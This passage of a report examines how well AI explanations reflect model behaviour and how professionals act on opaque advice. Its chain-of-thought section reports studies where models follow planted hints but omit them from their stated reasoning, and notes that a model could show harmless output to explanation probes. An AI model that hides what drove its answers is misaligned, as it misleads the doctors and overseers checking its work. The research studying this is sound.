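In the loan example, you can't tell from the SHAP scores of 13 and 17 that income and the missed payment interact. Their separate effects are 6 and 10 points, which would raise the risk from 10% to only 26%. The other 14 points appear only when an applicant has both problems, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. A model with no interaction would get the same scores if its risks were 10% for applicants with neither problem, 23% for the income problem alone, 27% for the missed payment alone and 40% for both.

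An applicant told that the missed payment contributed 17 points might expect that a clean record would have cut the risk from 40% to 23%, but the model's estimate would have been 16%. SHAP software can report interactions between pairs of inputs separately for some models, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs, far too many to list in a letter.

An explanation can even give a score of zero to the only input that matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs.

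| | Second input: yes | Second input: no |
|---|---|---|
| First input: yes | 1 | 1 |
| First input: no | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever the first input is "yes", so when both inputs are "yes", the second makes no difference. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. Revealing the first input before the second raises the prediction from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Revealing it after the second lowers the prediction from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so SHAP gives the first input zero and the second 0.25.

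Létoffé and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose a different calculation, based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output. A defender of SHAP could correctly reply that it instead shows how a case came to differ from the average, but few people reading a bar chart of SHAP scores would guess that an input with no bar could be the only one able to change the result.

SHAP also needs predictions from incomplete information, which most models cannot give, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people's records. It often treats the inputs as unrelated, which can produce an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) notes that someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit these unrealistic cases. The model could produce harmless-looking results for them and different results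 for real applicants.

### Different explanations of the same prediction

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Lenders who use both may get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

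The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts about each. The methods often disagreed, and they generally disagreed more on the loan data than on a criminal-justice dataset with only seven facts. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that, on the same loan data, two versions of SHAP and LIME found similar patterns for some inputs, such as the size and length of the loan, but did not always agree on the direction or strength of an input's effect.

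Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of them calculate different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. A gradient shows how a tiny change in an input would affect the output, whereas SHAP compares the case with an average one. The paper also cites a proof that no method can have every property people would like. These are good reasons not to call SHAP or LIME broken, but they don't help a lender who has to give one main reason for a refusal.

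Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model built from 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two lists of ten picked at random from the 17 available inputs would share about six. Their rankings matched only loosely, and that match could easily have been due to chance.

An explanation can depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of explanation method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made the same predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the SHAP rankings of the inputs differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type usually agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. Both explanations may be faithful, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But when a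 lender gives income as the main reason for a decision, the borrower learns something about the lender's choice of model, and not necessarily why people default.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A language model can describe its reasoning in words, so researchers can test whether that description leaves out something that affected the answer. They add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

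In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. The researchers then added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
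| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

A model that follows a user's hint may be doing what it was trained to do. Leaving the hint out of its explanation is harder to defend, because a reader would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. A subtler influence had little effect. When the right answer to every example question was B, the models still hardly ever chose B when it was wrong.

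The same researchers asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers took this as likely evidence that the steps were added after the model had reached its answer. It is weak evidence, because a sound diagnosis based on five symptoms should usually stay the same when one is removed. Deletions also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

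The 2025 study *Walk the Talk?* changed facts in 30 medical questions and compared each fact's effect on the answer with its role in the model's explanation. Clinical test results often had a large effect that the explanations did not reliably reflect. GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, and those of the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less so.

Some models write a long private chain of thought before a shorter response to the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined both the chain of thought and the response in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either giving made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer or simply asserting that the wrong answer was right. On 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model mentioned the added sentence.

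| Model | Gave the wrong answer after false evidence | After a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their responses mentioned it less often. Leaving it out can be harmless if the model ignored the assertion, but 61% to 88% of the responses that did not mention it gave the answer it suggested.

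The two models that reveal their private reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence far more often there, in 81% to 98% of cases. OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, so outsiders could not run the same check on it. A doctor who uses a commercial model usually sees only the response.

A misleading hint can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to trace this influence by stopping a model at different points and letting it continue many times. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought from the small DeepSeek model that never mentioned the hint but still ended with its answer. They pasted the opening part of each chain under the original question, without the hint, and let the model finish. When the hint had given false evidence, the wrong answer typically became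 as likely as not once they had pasted in about a third of the chain. When the hint had only asserted the answer, it took nearly three-quarters. That later shift may mean little, because the researchers had no ordinary chains for comparison, and models may often settle on an answer late.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint that influenced the answer. In one of its examples, a model correctly reasons that a computer needs a closed electrical path, but after a hint it reasons that the path must be open. The text shows the false step that led to the new answer, but not why the model changed its mind. A doctor checking a model's medical reasoning could catch such a step, but the text wouldn't be enough for an investigator to find out what caused the error.

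Partial explanations can therefore help people catch mistakes. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model read the outputs and flag answers that seemed influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the misled answers by reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% by reading any model's response. The true rates are probably lower, since the researchers wrote the smaller model's instructions after studying the same data.

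### Language models that explain credit decisions

The evidence from finance is thinner and comes from small models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut et al., 2025) tested four of them on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed professional licences from tables of figures. Each model was asked whether an input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and its answers were compared with its SHAP values. The best model's answers agreed in 57% of cases on average, where guessing would give 33%. But each prompt covered only one input, so the study measured the model's general expectations, not its account of a particular decision. SHAP is also an imperfect standard, as the loan example shows.

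Lenders are more likely to use a language model to put another model's reasons into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that these explanations generally matched the credit model poorly unless the language model received a ranked list of factors. Even with a list, the explanations may be wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model the four main factors in a credit decision and the direction of each. In one case they checked, it described three of the four as raising the risk, although the list showed that they lowered it.

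A larger model might well avoid that mistake, and software could catch it by comparing each direction in the text with the list. Even if the paragraph matched the list, the list might still misrepresent how the credit model reached its output.

### Reading a network's internal features

Researchers can also look inside the network. A network that reads X-rays turns each image into a long list of numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that list using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those images have in common.

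*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to large models trained on medical images. The resulting features reproduced up to 94% of the variation in the models' original image representations. Ten features were enough to recover up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks. This is progress, because a person can read ten features, but even in the best case about an eighth of the performance was missing.

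Naming the features is difficult. *MedSAE* (2025) used a language model to describe each feature of a chest X-ray model, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. Two of the best descriptions, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70, were of a normal chest X-ray, which gives little idea of how the model recognises disease. The paper also says that medical experts still need to check the names.

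*PSF-Med* (2026) uses internal features to study a fault in MedGemma, a medical model from Google that handles images and text. The model sometimes changes its answer about a scan when a user rephrases the question. The researchers examined the layer whose numbers best predicted these changes. The autoencoder used to extract features from that layer missed less than 1% of the variation, but about 77 features were active for each word or part of a word, so an explanation that listed them all would be accurate but nearly unreadable.

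None of these studies traced the full path from a scan to a diagnosis, and naming a feature does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. The approach is less useful for a typical credit model, whose inputs already have names such as income.

### The asthma rule and hidden cues in X-rays

The best-known success in inspecting a model involved one that anyone could read. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model produced written rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

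Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often. They did so because the hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A program that followed a rule treating asthma as a sign of lower risk might have sent them home. The researchers decided against using a neural network trained on the records, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would find.

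Rich Caruana and colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and returned to the problem with a newer kind of readable model. The model fits a separate curve for each fact about the patient, adds terms for a few pairs of facts, and sums the results. Asthma again appeared to be protective, but this time doctors could see the term and correct it. An accuracy test on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

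Catching the error required someone to read the model and know that the rule made no medical sense. A post-hoc method such as SHAP might well have shown the same pattern in the neural network, since even an incomplete explanation can expose a gross error. The danger of relying on an incomplete explanation is that it can leave out other errors.

Hidden cues are harder to find in X-rays because pixels aren't named variables. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on images from different American hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another. A network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could predict pneumonia well just by recognising the hospital. A network trained on images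 from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.82 on images from a third. Some heat maps highlighted the metal markers that staff place at the edge of the film, which was a clue to this shortcut, but the researchers needed the third hospital's images to measure how much accuracy the network lost.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9, which radiologists cannot do. They tested possible cues such as body size and bone density, but none explained the result. The networks often succeeded even when filtering had left the image unrecognisable to a person. Diagnostic software could therefore use race without anyone noticing, though the study does not show that it does. A hospital would have to compare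 error rates between groups of patients to find out whether the software does harm.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin argued in 2019 that if a post-hoc explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin concluded that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and that important decisions should therefore rely on models people can read directly. The strength of this argument depends largely on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

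For tabular data, using a readable model instead of an opaque one often sacrifices very little accuracy. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues' readable model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger set of hospital readmission records, it did about as well as the best opaque method. The type of readable model matters, since one that can fit curves will capture patterns that a plain weighted sum misses.

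There are exceptions. In the stock forecasts by Cao and colleagues, only opaque methods beat the human analysts. Evite and colleagues also note that scorecards and decision trees remain common in regulated lending because auditors can check them easily, but that they may lose accuracy when many inputs are related in complex ways.

A gain in AUC can also overstate what a lender would lose without it. Pratama and Tseng combined five complex models and raised the AUC by 0.014 over the best single one. The combination caught only six more defaults than a random forest, out of 1,422, at the cut-off they chose for decisions. Both are opaque, so this comparison doesn't show what a lender would lose by using a readable model. It suggests, though, that lenders should compare models by the loans they would approve or refuse. If a readable model performs nearly as well on that comparison, a lender has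 little reason to accept an opaque one that is hard to explain.

Opaque models are not always better on tabular data. The small language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested had average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

For images, Rudin's argument is much weaker. No doctor could read a scorecard that gave points to individual pixels, so a network has to extract useful features first. Some networks make part of this process visible. *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (2021), by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, describes one that compares the edge of a growth with stored examples that a radiologist can view. It matched the accuracy of comparable opaque networks, but on a small dataset, and the way it calculates similarity is still opaque.

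The gap is even wider for open-ended text. A simple model can sort letters by the words they contain, but no readable model is known to come close to the leading language models at diagnosing patients from written emergency records. A hospital that insisted on a readable model would give up most of what makes language models useful.

A hospital can sometimes have an opaque model produce a result that a person can check, rather than an explanation. For X-rays, if a radiologist wants to know where disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to mark it directly, because such networks located disease better than any of the eight heat maps. The radiologist still wouldn't know how the network found the area, but could look at the same part of the lung and judge whether it showed disease.

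## How professionals act on advice they cannot inspect

In experiments, professionals often follow an opaque system when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Explanations have helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice in some studies and had little effect in others. Many doctors say they would not need an explanation if the system were accurate enough.

### What doctors and bankers say they want

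For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines already print an automatic interpretation, and most of the clinicians did not trust it. One called such readings "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during training to ignore them. A junior doctor remembered being terrified when a machine reported a major heart attack that the doctor could not find in the trace.

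The clinicians were more hopeful about future AI. Most did not mind whether they could follow its reasoning, as long as it was guaranteed to be highly accurate. An emergency doctor said "I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed. Another pointed out that an experienced doctor's reading of an ECG rests partly on instinct. A few wanted explanations, to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines.

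Hospitals get only past test results, which don't guarantee that AI software will be right in future, and a doctor may not notice when it is wrong. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about errors of this kind. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, for example from a missed examination or an uncertain voice, whereas AI may give a wrong answer that sounds confident.

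The displays that doctors like may not help them catch such errors. The British clinicians liked coloured ECG traces that highlighted what the software had used. One said the colour "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which would include wrong conclusions.

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons mock-ups of five displays for software that outlines anatomy during an operation. On average, the surgeons rated a map of the model's certainty about each area highest, at 4.18 out of 5, and a saliency map lowest, at 3.62. A certainty map can show a surgeon where to be careful if the model is less accurate where it is less certain. The survey measured only preferences, not whether any display led to better decisions.

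Finance staff often need an explanation they can give to someone else. Evite and colleagues asked 20 finance professionals to rank accuracy, compliance with regulations, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They used the rankings to start a conversation and did not average them. In general, the interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before anyone would consider using it. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding then helped determine whether staff would adopt the system and could defend its output.

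A consultant who certifies AI systems told the researchers that a system without explanations would not get approval. Another interviewee, who worked in a less regulated market, seldom had to answer questions about how a model worked. The interviewees were mostly European, so the sample may overstate the demand for explanations elsewhere.

One interviewee described an opaque credit model that had helped a bank expand its credit card base by 40%. The data scientists showed SHAP charts to their business colleagues, who could not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. The data scientists had to simplify the explanation by grouping the inputs according to whether the score rose, fell or changed in a more complicated way as each input increased.

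Interviews like these cannot show whether a chart helps loan officers catch more of a credit model's mistakes. Medical researchers have tested the equivalent question for doctors more directly, by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information contradicts it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

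| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the second group of scans incorrectly.

The table compares right advice with wrong advice, but doesn't compare either with no advice. If radiologists working alone would have rated fewer than 80% of the scans correctly, wrong advice did less harm than the table suggests. The advice was also wrong far more often than that of real screening software, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many cancers its radiologists would miss because of such advice.

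Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, did include a baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

People can also make the same mistake as a machine without having seen its advice. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had an AI assistant suggest diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctors only in some, chosen at random. The assistant listened as 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients.

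When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, but they could also be due to chance.

Overall, the assistant helped. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. But the unaided doctors could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

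AI software can mislead radiologists when it fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the effect on a real screening programme would be much smaller. It also need not cancel out the benefit of AI, since radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers overall with AI.

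In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so excessive faith in machines cannot fully explain why bad advice misleads them.

Professionals can still make mistakes when they can inspect some of the evidence behind incorrect advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's medical record, labels each with a diagnostic criterion for autism, and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it has found. Doctors can check every underlined sentence. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who were still in training never gave the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians did so 66.7% of the time.

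Judging from the published percentages, this comparison rests on only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so it is weak evidence. The trained clinicians did slightly worse when the software was right (56.3%), probably by chance. But the trainees' results fit the pattern in the mammogram experiment, where the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to accept a mistake.

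Training doctors in AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm from the errors.

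### Doctors working with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving doctors a model that outperformed them did not raise their scores close to the model's. It should have done so if the doctors could recognise good advice. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

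The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%. (Researchers later tested o1-preview on the same six cases.)

Nobody knows for certain why the doctors gained so little. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use it. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The scoring may have favoured the model, since it gave separate points for supporting and opposing evidence, and a language model can easily write out a full list. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without a doctor,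 since clinicians had already examined these patients and summarised the facts.

Several of the same researchers then tested a more structured way of working with GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), using the same cases and scoring scheme with a new group of 70 doctors. The researchers gave the model standing instructions to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's assessment before giving their own, while the others answered first and then asked the model for a second opinion.

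| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before using the model | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after the model's second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's assessment first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on the doctors' unaided scores. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two arrangements, or between either and the model alone.

 

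The 75% is the score of the second-opinion doctors' first answers, not the score of a separate group. Some of those doctors' improvement may therefore have come from considering the same case twice. That can't explain the result for doctors who saw the model's assessment first. The doctors in this trial were also more used to AI than those in the earlier one, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the new way of working.

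The model's advice sometimes made doctors' decisions worse. Among the doctors who asked for a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all the doctors said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

Some of that confidence may have been misplaced, because the second opinion was not independent. The model had already received the doctor's answers, although it was instructed to disregard them in its own assessment. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before sharing their own.

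The quality of the advice can also depend on the person asking for it. In a study of brain scans reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers described what they saw to a language model, which then helped with the diagnosis. The least experienced readers gained the most from its help, but they were also likely to get worse advice, because the model was more accurate when it worked from experienced readers' descriptions.

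### Whether explanations improve decisions

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare advice with and without it. *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons judged the grade of brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that the surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanatory heat map.

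The model's prediction clearly helped the surgeons, but the further gain from the heat map could easily be due to chance. When the heat maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%, so the surgeons ended up about as accurate as the model.

Other experiments have found that explanations improved accuracy. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an explainable system and 79.1% with an opaque one. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, so the gain presumably came from fewer false alarms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the balanced accuracy of 51 dermatologists rose from 77.8% when they saw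 only the AI's prediction to 81.0% when they also saw an explanation.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports that clinicians deciding on referrals for glaucoma, an eye disease, tended to follow wrong AI recommendations more often when an explanation came with them. The clinicians did better with AI than without it, but still did not outperform the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

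Poor explanations may account for some of the disappointing results, since a heat map can misrepresent what a network used. But better explanations don't necessarily make a large difference. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists screened images for diabetic eye disease with a model whose design makes its reasoning easier to inspect. The model's predictions improved their accuracy, and its explanations had only a small additional effect, though they made the doctors faster and helped them with mild disease. A study of six doctors is too small to establish how much better explanations help.

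Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Decisions improved in 23 of 34, but this count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the neurosurgeon study, where nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had got wrong, and the results were positive in two and negative in two.

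The review also describes a working emergency department where 45 doctors received AI readings of chest X-rays, with heat maps, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn those heat maps by hand, so the result can't be due to a faulty explanation method.

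An explanation helps a doctor catch a mistake only if it looks less convincing when the model is wrong. A patch of colour over the lower left lung on a scan looks much the same whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Some researchers have tried showing doctors similar past cases, or arguments for and against a diagnosis, instead. Ud Din and colleagues found these methods promising. In one study, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the studies were small, with 16 clinicians in that one and ten in the test of opposing arguments.

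Written reasoning also gives a doctor more to check than a heat map does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The second received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third received a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth received a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

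| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone.

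However, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received slightly better advice. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the reasoning had no significant effect.

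The reasoning may still have been useful. Matching left less data and removed some of the cases where advice could have made the most difference. Another analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning. The experiment does not show how much of the 12.2 points came from the explanation and how much from better answers.

Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes. The last column of the table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. The list itself may have misled radiologists, because five named possibilities can give the impression that nothing else needs considering. GPT-4 alone did better than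 every group of radiologists.

### When a human check makes results worse

A person who reviews a model's output can correct its mistakes but can also overturn right answers. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but overturns 90 of its 900 right answers.

| | Model right (900 cases) | Model wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 810 | 60 |
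| Final answer wrong | 90 | 40 |

The reviewer fixes 60 errors and introduces 90 new ones. The final accuracy is 870 out of 1,000, or 87%, which is worse than the model's 90%. In general:

Final accuracy = p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × c

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This means (1 − p) × c must be greater than p × w, where p is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. If the model is right 90% of the time, right answers outnumber errors nine to one, so c must be more than nine times w. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors must therefore overturn fewer than 6.7% of the right answers to improve accuracy.

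The same reviewer would be valuable with a weaker model.

| Model alone | Model with this reviewer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 98% | 89.4% |

A real reviewer would probably learn to overrule a better model less often. But a better model makes fewer errors, so the reviewer must also be more selective about when to overrule it to do more good than harm.

The mammogram experiment shows how this can work out with real radiologists. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test scans, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82.3% of those scans and for 45.5% of the others:

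0.70 × 82.3 + 0.30 × 45.5 = 71%

They therefore did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion. The same calculation gives 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, who would have done better by copying them all, even though almost a third were wrong.

Accuracy can be the wrong measure because some errors do more harm than others. In the example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer introduces 1.5 times as many errors as they correct, but the review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as the new ones. For example, a hospital might accept 90 unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid 60 missed cancers.

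Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases may also help. Suppose the model marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. The same reviewer, checking only these 200, would correct 36 errors and make 14 right answers wrong. The final accuracy would be 92.2%, compared with 90% for the model alone, and the reviewer would have a fifth as many answers to check. The gain depends on the model being less accurate on the answers it marks as uncertain, and nobody would catch the 40 errors among the other 800 answers.

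An organisation can find out whether its reviewers help only if it records the model's answer, the reviewer's decision and what turned out to be true. A hospital can often learn the outcome by following its patients. This is harder for a bank. If a loan officer overrules the model to grant a loan, the borrower's repayments will show whether the officer was right, but if the officer overrules it to refuse one, there are no repayments, and the bank may never learn that it turned away a good customer.

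## Failures and drift in systems already in use

Several systems kept making serious mistakes for months or years after hospitals and investment firms started using them. In medicine, researchers usually found the faults by comparing thousands of past outputs with what happened to the patients. In finance, the best-documented failures came from programming errors, fixed trading rules and poor controls, and regulators did not blame a learned model for any of them.

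### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days, so hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which alerts staff when a score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

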